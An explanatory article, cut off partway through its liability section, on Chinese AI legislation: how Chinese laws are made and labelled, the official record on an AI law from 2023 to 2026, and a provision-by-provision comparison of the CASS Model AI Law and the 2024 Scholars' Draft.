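# Chinese scholars' draft AI laws mistaken for official legislation

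## How a Chinese law is made, and how far the AI law has got

The Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft are complete drafts of an AI law for China, written by legal academics. A research group under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first version of the Model AI Law in August 2023. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and six co-authors published the Scholars' Draft on 16 March 2024. Readers have mistaken both for government drafts, and so for evidence of what Beijing had decided to regulate and how soon. The government has had AI legislation on its agenda since 2023, but by November 2026 it had published no draft.

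### From work plan to promulgation

A national law usually begins as an item in a legislative plan. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's full legislature, meets once a year, and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most laws in between. The Standing Committee has adopted five-year legislative plans since 1993 and yearly ones since 2008, according to the archive of NPC Observer, a website on the Chinese legislature. The State Council, China's central government, issues its own yearly plan for bills that its ministries are preparing. The Communist Party is involved in both. Its Central Committee approved the government's 2025 plan before ministries received it, according to the State Council's covering circular, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025).

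A bill's category in a legislative plan matters more than its inclusion. The current plan, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions and 19 for first review during the year. Below them are the preparatory items (预备审议项目), which ministries or committees are still studying or drafting. The Standing Committee will review these 视情, "as circumstances allow", so listing an item there does not guarantee that anyone will submit a bill that year.

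Bills in the higher classes are delayed too. The State Council's annex *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) lists 16 bills that the government meant to submit that year, with the ministry drafting each. One was a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which did not reach the Standing Committee until August 2026.

That bill took the usual route. The Ministry of Public Security, which enforces the traffic rules, wrote the draft. The Ministry of Justice then reviewed it on the government's behalf, as it generally does with ministries' drafts. It had finished 37 such reviews of laws and regulations by mid-September 2026, according to Qi (2026), *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目*. The State Council approved the text, which made it a government bill, and on 25 August the justice minister, He Rong, presented it to the Standing Committee in the State Council's name, according to Zhang and Peng (2026),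 *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*. The State Council sent the legislature 60 bills between 2021 and 2025, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

Sometimes the legislature drafts the law. The NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee formed a team with 18 agencies to write a Digital Economy Promotion Law, and work began in May 2024, according to the *February 2025* issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Wei, 2025).

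Under the Legislation Law, which governs lawmaking, only certain bodies and groups may submit a bill. They include the State Council, the Council of Chairpersons (the Standing Committee's leadership), the NPC's special committees, the Central Military Commission, the National Supervisory Commission, the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate. Ten members of the Standing Committee acting together may also submit one. At the NPC's annual session, a provincial or other delegation can introduce a bill, as can any group of 30 or more delegates. They introduced 226 in March 2026 (Wei, 2026, *2025 Recording & Review Report*), and special committees spend the rest of the year deciding what to recommend about them. Universities and research institutes cannot submit bills, so a professor who has drafted a law must persuade an eligible body or group to submit it.

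The Standing Committee normally gives a bill three readings. It can hold only two if there is broad agreement, and it can pass a narrow amendment after one. After the first reading, it ordinarily publishes the text for at least 30 days of public comment. Wei records that the comment period for a revision of the Civil Aviation Law ran from 25 February to 26 March 2025. The Committee does not publish the text after every reading, however. At the same February session, lawmakers reviewed a Private Economy Promotion Law but did not release the draft at the time.

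Between readings, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text, and the Council of Chairpersons decides what goes to the next session. Outside experts have a recognised role at this stage, commenting on a bill that already exists. Zhang and Peng describe how the second draft of a new bankruptcy law incorporated suggestions from Standing Committee members, local authorities and experts, including tighter limits on people who are personally liable for a failed company's debts. A majority of the Standing Committee's full membership must then vote for the law, and the president signs the order that promulgates it.

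Many drafts never get that far. The Ministry of Public Security released a draft Detention Centers Law for comment in 2017. At the end of 2024, the ministry was still preparing a version for the State Council to review, according to the committee reports that Wei read.

### What the label on a draft means

The title of a Chinese legal text usually includes its status, in brackets after the name of the law. The different labels all tend to become "draft law" in English.

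| Label | English | Who issues it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 草案 | Official draft | A state body with power to propose laws | A bill for the legislature to review |
| 征求意见稿 | Draft for comment | Usually a ministry or other government agency | Official but provisional; the agency may rewrite or shelve it |
| 建议稿 | Suggested draft | Usually scholars, universities or associations | A proposal, with no place in the procedure |
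| 示范法 | Model law | Any expert body | A pattern for lawmakers to borrow from, with no legal force |

When the Standing Committee consults the public, its text keeps the label 草案 (draft), with the reading number added from the second reading on. A 征求意见稿 (draft for comment) normally comes from a lower-level agency still working on its own text. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, also uses that label for administrative rules that never go to the legislature.

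The academic drafts are openly labelled as suggestions. The first version of the CASS text is labelled a model law and an "Expert Suggestion Draft" in DigiChina's English *Translation* (2023), which Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, organised. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, introduces it as an unofficial scholars' draft. Zhang and co-authors labelled their text 学者建议稿, a suggested draft from scholars. The law firm Akin Gump kept that meaning when it listed the text under the heading *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024).

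The State Council's work plans can cause confusion because they speak of preparing to submit a law's 草案 (draft) years before there is any bill to submit. In these plans, "draft AI law" refers to a document that officials intend to produce. A reader who sees the phrase and then finds the full text of an AI law online can easily assume that the text is the government's draft.

### Why scholars write whole statutes

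Scholars put work into complete drafts that have no official standing because officials sometimes ask for them and sometimes use them. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan commits it to closer contact with the China Law Society, think tanks and research institutes, so that it can use their findings in its own work. A drafting office can borrow more easily from a text already in articles and chapters than from a journal paper. Scholars writing such a text also have to settle questions that a paper can leave open, such as which agency is in charge and how large the fines are.

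The best-known precedent is the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy statute. A government office asked a team at CASS, the academy the Model AI Law also came from, to work on the subject, and the team completed a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft was no longer suitable. Despite the official request, little of the draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Graham Webster of DigiChina gives this history in Webster and Zhou, in *Forum*, drawing on an interview with Zhou Hanhua, a CASS scholar.

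This is a single case, and Webster also points out that scholars' proposals sometimes feed directly into legislative work and influence the official draft. But particular ideas can be dropped, as happened with the privacy law. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the forum, recalls that Zhou Hanhua and others had pressed for a new agency devoted to personal data. The law instead made the Cyberspace Administration the coordinator and left supervision divided among several ministries and regulators. The Model AI Law's proposal for a single National AI Office faces the same obstacle.

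### The official record on AI, 2023 to 2026

AI legislation entered the government's programme with the State Council's plan for 2023, which included preparing a draft AI law for the Standing Committee to review. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the plan to 6 June 2023. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) said only that China was "considering drafting" national legislation. The Standing Committee's five-year plan, which runs from 2023, lists "healthy development of AI" only as a research project, the category for subjects not yet ready for a bill.

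In May 2024 the State Council again listed the draft AI law as a preparatory item, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Standing Committee's plan, released on 8 May according to NPC Observer (2024), also included AI among its preparatory items, but under the looser heading of the healthy development of AI rather than as a draft AI law.

In July 2024, Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a speech on the future law, which Geopolitechs recorded. Wang wanted to interpret existing law flexibly first, let local governments or the State Council make rules for particular uses, and deal with urgent problems through small, quick statutes or amendments. Geopolitechs concluded that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years. In its year-end report, an NPC committee told delegates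 who had proposed an AI law that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had a "framework draft", as Wei reported. This is the clearest sign in the record of an official text of any kind, but the ministry's draft has not been published.

In 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from its legislative plan, where it had been listed for two years. The annex to the plan of 14 May lists 16 bills for submission and another 25 as preparatory, from telecommunications to customs, but no AI law. The Standing Committee kept AI legislation in its own plan for the year, and in March it promised in its work report to intensify research on the subject, as China Daily reported. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". The State Council's omission does not prove that drafting had stopped, since AI legislation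 was still in the Standing Committee's plan. But anyone who still cited the 2023 and 2024 plans as proof of an imminent law was relying on an entry that the State Council had not renewed.

Lawmakers did pass an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that year. The draft went to a Standing Committee session that opened on 24 October 2025. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said beforehand that it would support research on algorithms and other key technologies, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen the monitoring of AI risks, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025). The amendment added a new Article 20, which commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal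 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Wang Hongyu had described this kind of amendment in 2024 as a way to act before any general law is passed.

In early 2026, the NPC committees' reports on delegates' bills from the previous year gave no meaningful update on the AI law, according to Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. In March the justice minister said that the government would accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), so the law still appeared to be at the research stage.

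The language became stronger on 11 May 2026, when the State Council and the Standing Committee released their plans. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* quotes both entries. The State Council undertook to "improve AI governance and speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI", and to speed up separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms, supply-chain security and important uses of AI. "Comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) is a broader phrase than the "draft AI law" of 2023 and 2024, and it does not commit the government to a particular title. The Standing Committee made a weaker commitment. Its preparatory class first names 22 laws, 6 of them new and 16 for revision, then lists AI in a group of four subjects without titles, alongside fiscal and tax rules, support for agriculture and online violence. The bodies concerned are to continue research and drafting, with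 review to follow as circumstances allow.

Views differ on how soon that might be. Zhi Zhenfeng, a CASS legal scholar, told Legal Daily that China would make rules for separate fields first and a unified AI law once conditions are ripe. Zhi said the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the record of existing regulation, and listed priorities for the next three to five years but gave no date for the law. This is one scholar's view, but it fits the Standing Committee's entry better than the State Council's.

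Officials have since sounded more urgent. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said on 31 July it would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to IThome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 23 October the Party's cyberspace commission issued a five-year informatisation plan that calls for "basic legislation" on AI, among other subjects, as Cheng (2026) reported in *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发*. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the planning agency's innovation and high-technology department, said on 3 November that China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and build the main framework of a body of AI law, with further rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, added that the country still had no national statute devoted to AI.

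These statements are evidence of political will, but none of them is a step in the legislative procedure, and the planning agency was not the body the NPC committee had named as the lead drafter. The day after Wang Ruomeng spoke, the Council of Chairpersons settled which drafts to send to the Standing Committee's session. According to Legal Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议 听取有关草案和议案审议情况汇报 赵乐际主持* (2026), the drafts dealt with public-interest litigation, Antarctica, water, cross-border corruption and changes to 15 existing laws. The only AI item was the ratification of a treaty to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

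No official draft of an AI law has appeared, either as a 草案 from the legislature or a 征求意见稿 from a ministry. Scholars have continued to write their own drafts, and according to Caixin, Zhejiang University added another 建议稿 in October 2026.

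## The Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

The Model AI Law came out of a CASS research project on how China reviews the ethics of AI and regulates it. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, chaired the project, according to Webster and Zhou in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, DigiChina's forum on the draft. In an accompanying note, the drafters presented the draft as a reference for legislative work and said they expected to revise it in a version 2.0. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that consumers' distrust was limiting the AI industry's growth and that clear regulatory duties would improve the business environment.

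CASS released version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, though Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)”* gives the 16th. ("Demonstration law" is another translation of "model law".) The 15th has better support. Trivium China's newsletter *An artificial artificial intelligence law*, dated Friday 18 August 2023, put the release on Tuesday, which was the 15th. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give the same date in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They were well placed to know, since their names also appear on a later version of the Model AI Law.

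The full English text is in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited Concordia AI's translation, and DigiChina published it as a guest contribution without checking its accuracy. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so the translators wrote "safety", "security" or "safety/security" according to what they thought each passage meant. The number of mentions of AI safety in the English text therefore depends partly on their choices.

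Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. It places duties on developers, who design and train AI systems, and on providers, who offer them commercially or to the public. It also applies to activity abroad that affects national security, the public interest or the rights of people and organisations in China. One chapter is about promoting AI through shared computing power, public data, university courses and government purchasing.

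### A single regulator

Article 12 puts a new National AI Office in charge of both developing and regulating AI, with counterparts in the provinces and larger cities. Under Article 51 the office would write rules, organise technical standards, monitor and audit AI systems, run early-warning and emergency schemes, handle complaints and investigate violations. Other articles would let it issue permits, summon companies whose systems pose significant risks, order them to suspend work and fine them.

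The drafters wanted a National AI Office to stop several agencies from regulating the same thing. Mingli Shi, writing in Webster and Zhou's forum, connected the proposal to a Chinese expression for this problem, "nine dragons governing water". Shi doubted that a new office would be enough, since several agencies still supervise privacy even though the privacy law names a coordinator. Shi argued that the office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that existing agencies would have to lose some of theirs.

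The draft largely meets the first condition but not the second. Article 12 directs other government and military departments to cooperate with the office according to their existing responsibilities, and it removes none of those responsibilities. An internet regulator that already supervised a chatbot could continue to do so after the office opened. Unless lawmakers also amended the rules that give those agencies their powers, the office might simply become one more regulator with overlapping authority.

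Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, expected a dedicated regulator to be hard to create. Existing regulators have authority over some of the issues AI raises, such as competition and data privacy, and over the industries that use it. Chen argued that setting clear limits on the new regulator's power would first require working out which new harms existing laws cannot address.

The drafters did not answer that directly. Much of Article 14, on monopolies, consumer rights, reputation and privacy, deals with matters that other laws and agencies already cover. The case for a specialist office is stronger for duties that cut across industries, such as supervising general-purpose models or ensuring that people can take control of an automated system. But those duties fill only a few of the 73 articles, and they might justify a smaller body than the one in Article 12.

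Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird warned in the forum that different filing requirements and security assessments could overlap, making compliance harder for companies that operate globally. The Cyberspace Administration already runs a register of algorithms, which had more than 2,500 entries by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. The Model AI Law would add its own filings, and its text does not merge the two systems.

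### One company and the negative list

The main tool of the Model AI Law is the negative list, which names the AI products and services that need a government permit. All others need only a filing. Article 23 gives the office the lead in drawing up and updating the list. The office must consider how important a product is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or misused it.

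An invented company, Qinghe Power Software, wants to build an AI system to balance the load on city electricity networks. If the office has listed such systems, Article 24 requires Qinghe to get a permit before it starts research and development, and also before it offers the product to customers. Requiring a permit before development is demanding, because a regulator would be judging a system that does not yet exist.

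To qualify, Qinghe must be a legal entity established in China, and the main person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. It needs specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, and working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It also needs technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding. A foreign developer could therefore apply only through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen in charge. For products not on the list, Article 41 requires only that a foreign company set up an office or name a representative in China.

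Qinghe's application must include evidence on all these points, plus a list of technical documents, summaries of the logs from its safeguards and a security assessment report. A company that has not begun development would probably have no logs to summarize. The drafters seem to have had an existing product in mind when they wrote Article 26, even though they required the permit before research begins.

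Say the office accepts the application on 1 March. It has 10 working days for a preliminary review, in which it checks the papers and can ask for corrections. If Qinghe does not supply them and has no good reason, the office treats the application as withdrawn. If the papers are complete, the office must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, by 15 April. The head of the office can approve 10 more days, to 25 April, and the office must then explain the delay to Qinghe. If the office refuses the application, it must do so in writing and give reasons. Article 27 does not specify what happens if the office misses the deadline.

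Once Qinghe has the permit, it must display the permit number on the product. The permit states how long it lasts and what it covers, but the draft sets no standard term. Qinghe can apply to renew it six months before it expires. It must apply again sooner if it goes beyond the permitted scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the system's risks. A company that updates its software every few weeks might have to apply often, depending on how strictly the office judges changes in risk.

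The office may suspend Qinghe's permit and set a deadline for corrections after a major security incident, or after repeated incidents or penalties. It may revoke the permit if Qinghe misses the deadline or has another incident or penalty after the suspension. Under Article 63, a company that operates without a permit faces a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

Now suppose Qinghe also makes a chatbot that answers questions about electricity bills, and the office has not listed it. Qinghe must test the chatbot for security, but it can then launch without approval. Within 10 working days of the launch, it must file its contact details, a safety self-assessment, and the product's name, form, field of use and algorithm types. Under Article 45, the authority has 30 working days to register a complete filing and publish the number, or 10 working days to ask for anything missing, and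 the chatbot stays on the market during this time. Qinghe must also report changes within 10 working days and audit its data, models and outputs at least once every two years.

Whether the system is light or heavy therefore depends on the office's list, which could cover a handful of dangerous systems or most of the industry. The drafters named no product or service that belongs on it and gave only the broad considerations in Article 23. Jason Zhou, a researcher at Concordia AI, pointed out in Webster and Zhou's forum that they also left unclear how the list relates to the ethics reviews run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. Shi warned that a long or vague list could slow the technology down, which the drafters were trying to avoid. Article 73 requires the office to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect, which would give companies some notice, but lawmakers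 could still pass the law without having seen the list.

The name has also caused confusion. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to the forum, described the list as covering firms and services that are "off-limits". But a company can develop and sell a listed product once it has a permit, and Dorwart noted that the draft contains no list of banned uses. The draft adds to the confusion by using the same term in Article 59 for foreign organisations that the office could bar from China, which is much closer to a blacklist.

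### Foundation models and human control

Article 43 sets special duties for developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. The drafters did not define the term or say whether such models belong on the negative list, but the duties apply either way.

The Model AI Law would require a foundation model developer to manage risks to national security, the public and the economy, and to keep proper systems for managing its models and data. The developer would have to write fair rules for the companies that build on its model, help them meet their own obligations and stop serving any that seriously break the law. It would also have to publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise its development work.

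These rules would make the developer a kind of regulator of its own customers. Chen described this as a "gate-keeper" role and saw it as progress over China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which treat both model developers and the businesses using their models as service providers. Under the Model AI Law, most duties fall on the provider that markets a product. But the developer must supply what the provider needs to explain the system's decisions and assess its risks, and so cannot escape responsibility through a contract or by claiming business secrecy. The independent supervisory body seems weaker, because Article 43 does not specify who appoints its members or whether they can stop a project.

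Article 50 requires providers of products on the negative list to ensure that people can intervene in an automated system, or take it over, at any time. In Qinghe's case, a grid operator would have to be able to override the software while it was running. Jason Zhou read this article and the foundation model rules as evidence that Chinese and international experts were converging on concerns about advanced AI. That is a fair reading of what this group of scholars thought in 2023. However, the takeover duty applies only to providers on the negative list. For everyone else, Article 4 makes human control a general principle but doesn't specify how to achieve it.

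### Trials, countermeasures and fines

Several provisions make the system more lenient for companies in China. Under Article 56, the office would have to create a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under supervision with reduced duties or liability. The office would decide the entry conditions, how the scheme runs and how much relief companies receive. Under Article 55, it would also list minor violations that bring no penalty, and under Article 69, a company that repairs its compliance system could escape punishment. Prosecutors could drop some criminal cases for the same reason.

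Under Article 59, if a foreign organisation's AI work harms Chinese citizens' rights, national security or the public interest, the office could restrict or ban its AI activities in China. Article 60 would allow China to respond in kind if another country imposes discriminatory restrictions on it in AI research, investment or trade, but does not specify which agency would decide or what form the response would take.

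Article 61 sets two levels of fines. For an ordinary breach, the office orders the company to correct it and to suspend or stop providing the product, issues a warning and confiscates illegal gains. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million, and the managers responsible face fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. In serious cases, the maximum rises to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue, with fines of RMB 100,000 to 1 million for individuals. If Qinghe had revenue of RMB 2 billion, 4% would be RMB 80 million. The Model Law does not specify which limit applies when the two differ.

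Victims could also sue. Article 66 makes developers and providers liable for damage if they neglected their duties under the law, unless they can prove they were not at fault.

The penalty chapter still has errors. Article 63, on working without a permit, cites Article 32, on the public's right to ask the office for explanations, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit rule. Article 61 covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but this range omits Article 33, on testing before release, and includes Article 51, which lists the office's own tasks. Officials would have had to correct such errors before using the text as a bill.

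### Versions 1.1 to 3.0

The team revised the text within weeks, and CASS issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), this version specifies safety issues and the division of responsibilities, and further revisions are expected.

Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports that CASS and the Internet Society of China launched version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 at a conference they hosted with Tsinghua, Tongji, Shanghai Jiao Tong and other universities. The drafters now came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The advisers' involvement gave the text a better chance of reaching officials but did not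 make it an official draft, and they were not submitting it on the government's behalf.

Version 2.0 had more on open-source AI, which its makers publish for others to use and modify. Chen had criticised version 1.0 for treating such models like any others, even though some come from researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work. The new version proposed open-source communities and guidelines for companies. Global Times reported that it also added intellectual property rules on training data, protecting what AI systems generate and identifying infringement. Wang and colleagues list further additions: an expert committee on AI ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for spending on AI safety. The drafters kept the split between permits and filing. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), this was meant to avoid compliance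 burdens that would unsettle the industry.

The drafters launched version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum held by the China Law Society's research association for cyber and information law, Legal Daily reported. The multilingual edition, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, followed on 28 June with 30 named authors. The drafters extended ethics review across the whole life of an AI system and proposed a procedure for checking whether old and new policies still suit the technology. They also added protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and more help for small companies.

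The drafters paid particular attention to copyright and liability. They proposed clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and a stronger "safe harbour", which limits the liability of generative AI services when their output infringes someone's rights, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). They also suggested how legislation could handle AI in medicine and finance. The revisions after version 1.0 added substantial support for the industry but kept the permit system.

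Both later versions keep the negative list, and the published summaries of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and of version 3.0 describe it as the basis of the licensing system. It is less clear whether they keep the National AI Office. Wang and colleagues, writing after version 2.0 came out, still describe the Model AI Law as recommending a national AI authority to coordinate regulation. The summary of version 3.0, which appears to be the latest version, refers only to "technically capable supervisory bodies" and does not name a central office. It is therefore safest to attribute the National AI Office, under that name and with the powers in Article 51, to version 1.0.

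## The 2024 Scholars' Draft and how it differs

Seven people wrote the Scholars' Draft. Six are legal academics: Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Akin Gump credited the draft to seven law schools, omitting this link to the government. The link is weak, because Cheng was only one of the seven writers and the ministry did not issue the draft.

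The group presented its draft in Beijing on 16 March 2024, Global Times reported. The Digital Rule of Law Institute at Han's university posted the text on its WeChat account the same day. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, translated it into English as Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), dated 2 May. The translation has 96 articles in nine chapters.

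### Zhang Linghan's case for promoting development

Zhang argued in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?", 2024) that the law should aim to promote development. Zhang wants it to set out general principles and suit the stage China has reached, with lawmakers improving it step by step.

Zhang gave more of the reasoning in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a symposium in Beihang University's social sciences journal to which drafters of both texts contributed. Zhang calls the United States the front-runner in AI and China a "leading chaser", and argues that for a country in that position "not developing is the greatest insecurity", a line taken from a 2023 People's Daily report on Premier Li Qiang. Zhang therefore thinks the law should lighten companies' duties and leave them some room for mistakes.

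This argument depends on regulation being a large part of what holds Chinese companies back, and Cheng's essay in the symposium only partly supports it. Cheng reports that small AI companies generally know little about the existing rules, and warns that treating all companies alike could favour the big ones. But the long-term problems Cheng lists for the industry are a lack of original theory, weak supply chains and pressure from the United States, which lighter duties would do little to solve. The draft's chapter on promotion might do more, since it offers shared computing power, public data, tax credits and priority in government purchasing.

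The drafters differed in emphasis. In an essay, Yang describes safety as the precondition for AI's long-term development and calls for a ban on using faces or fingerprints to make certain judgements about people. Yang also wants the law to prevent emotion monitoring at work and in schools. The draft restricts the use of biometric and personal data but contains no outright ban of this kind, which puts it closer to Zhang's position on this point.

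The Scholars' Draft promotes AI development but also protects users and workers. Article 35 lets a person whose rights an AI system may significantly affect ask for an explanation, reject a fully automated decision and have a human take part in a new one. Article 37 forbids employers to punish or dismiss workers on the basis of AI alone.

### Critical AI

The draft reserves its heaviest duties for critical AI. Article 50 covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and use. Other laws could add more cases. The draft gives no figures for the foundation model threshold, so its reach would depend on officials, much like that of the negative list in the Model AI Law.

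Qinghe Power Software, the invented company from the previous section, makes software for balancing electricity networks. The software would probably count as critical AI because it would run in critical infrastructure. If it were on the negative list, Qinghe would need a permit before starting development. Under the Scholars' Draft, Qinghe could develop and sell it without a permit, unless another law required a licence (Article 49). It would still have to assess the security risks before launch, as all developers and providers must under Article 42, and keep the report for at least three years.

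The special duties begin when the authorities identify Qinghe's software as critical and notify the company, which then has seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform (Article 53). The department in charge has 30 working days to complete the filing or ask for more material.

From then on, Qinghe must:

- run a dedicated security management unit and name a person responsible for AI protection, whose contact details it publishes (Article 52)
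- assess the system's security at least once a year, itself or through an outside firm, fix any problems and report to the authorities (Article 54)
- tell users about security risks it finds and give them a workable way to supervise the system (Article 55)
- keep an emergency plan and activate it immediately after an incident (Article 56)
- report a merger, division or dissolution (Article 57).

No article requires a company to report that its own system might be critical, or to wait for a decision before launching. A dangerous product could therefore be in use for some time before the notice brought it under the annual assessments and the rest of the special regime. The drafters accepted that risk so that companies would not need a permit.

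The draft has no general filing requirement for ordinary AI. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law would require Qinghe to file its chatbot for questions about electricity bills, but under the draft the chatbot would need registration only if another law or regulation required it. Qinghe would still have to prevent the chatbot from generating illegal content, put invisible identifiers in its output and report major security incidents. Cheng therefore understated the draft's scope in describing it to Global Times as regulating only "key AI".

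Cheng also contrasted the draft with the European Union's AI Act, calling the Act comprehensive and strict. At the Beihang symposium two months later, Cheng cited the Act as a precedent for concentrating on high-risk systems, since most of its duties apply only to them. The Act differs from the draft in prohibiting some uses of AI altogether, but the two are closer than Cheng's first contrast suggested in how they concentrate the heaviest duties on a limited class of systems.

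### General-purpose AI

Article 77 sets separate rules for general-purpose AI, which Article 94 defines as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in several fields. Developers must make it safe and trustworthy through methods such as value alignment, which is technical work to keep a system's behaviour in line with human values. They must also assess its safety regularly, according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities.

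The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most tasks. In a note, the translators prefer "general AI" because of the definition in Article 94, although "AGI" still appears in the heading of Article 77. A rule for AGI might not apply to any existing system, but the Article 94 definition could already cover a capable chatbot. That definition sets no minimum size, unlike the foundation model category in Article 50, so a model could fall under Article 77 without being critical AI.

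Article 77 of the Scholars' Draft names value alignment, and Model Law 1.0 has no equivalent provision that does. But Article 77 is only one sentence long and does not specify which values a developer should use, how often it should run the assessments or what result would keep a model off the market.

### Training data and AI-generated work

Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without asking the owner or paying. The use must differ from the material's original purpose or function, and must not interfere with the normal use of the material or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The developer must also mark the source conspicuously, but the drafters did not explain how to do that for a model trained on millions of works.

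Cheng argued for such a rule by saying that Chinese companies mostly train large models on foreign open-source datasets. According to Cheng, domestic datasets draw mainly on government portals and news sites, and copyright makes it hard to add commercial data or academic databases. Cheng also pointed to more permissive treatment abroad, especially in Japan. Chinese law was unsettled at the time. In *Regulating AI in China*, McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) found no reported Chinese case on whether developers could train on unlicensed work. They also noted that the 2023 generative AI measures require respect for intellectual property without explaining what this means for training.

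Under Article 36, a text or picture made with AI can receive copyright protection if it meets the ordinary conditions of the Copyright Law, depending on how much the user contributed. The same approach applies to inventions and patents. Only a person or legal entity, not the AI system, can hold the rights. The provider and the user can agree on who owns the work, and if they have no clear agreement, the user owns it. A user who claims protection must disclose whether AI generated most of the content.

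The focus on the user's contribution follows a 2023 decision in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the user had written dozens of lines of prompts and adjusted the picture over several rounds. As McLellan and colleagues explain, the same court had refused protection in 2018 for an article that software generated automatically, and in 2022 the Hangzhou Internet Court refused it for a chatbot's messages because they lacked originality. None of these decisions was binding on later cases, but Article 36 would have made the focus on the user's contribution a national rule.

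### Liability, penalties and exemptions

For ordinary AI, Article 85 makes a provider liable for damage if the provider failed to meet its obligations under the law. For critical AI, it reverses the burden of proof, so the provider is liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. If Qinghe's network software caused a blackout, Qinghe would have to show that it had acted properly. A factory that lost production would not have to show what Qinghe did wrong, which would be difficult without access to the code and logs. The Model AI Law presumes fault for all AI, so the Scholars' Draft is easier here on providers of ordinary products.

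Article 90 covers companies that build on someone else's foundation model. If their product breaks the law and causes harm, they are responsible. The foundation model provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to act. Open-source models are exempt from this shared liability.

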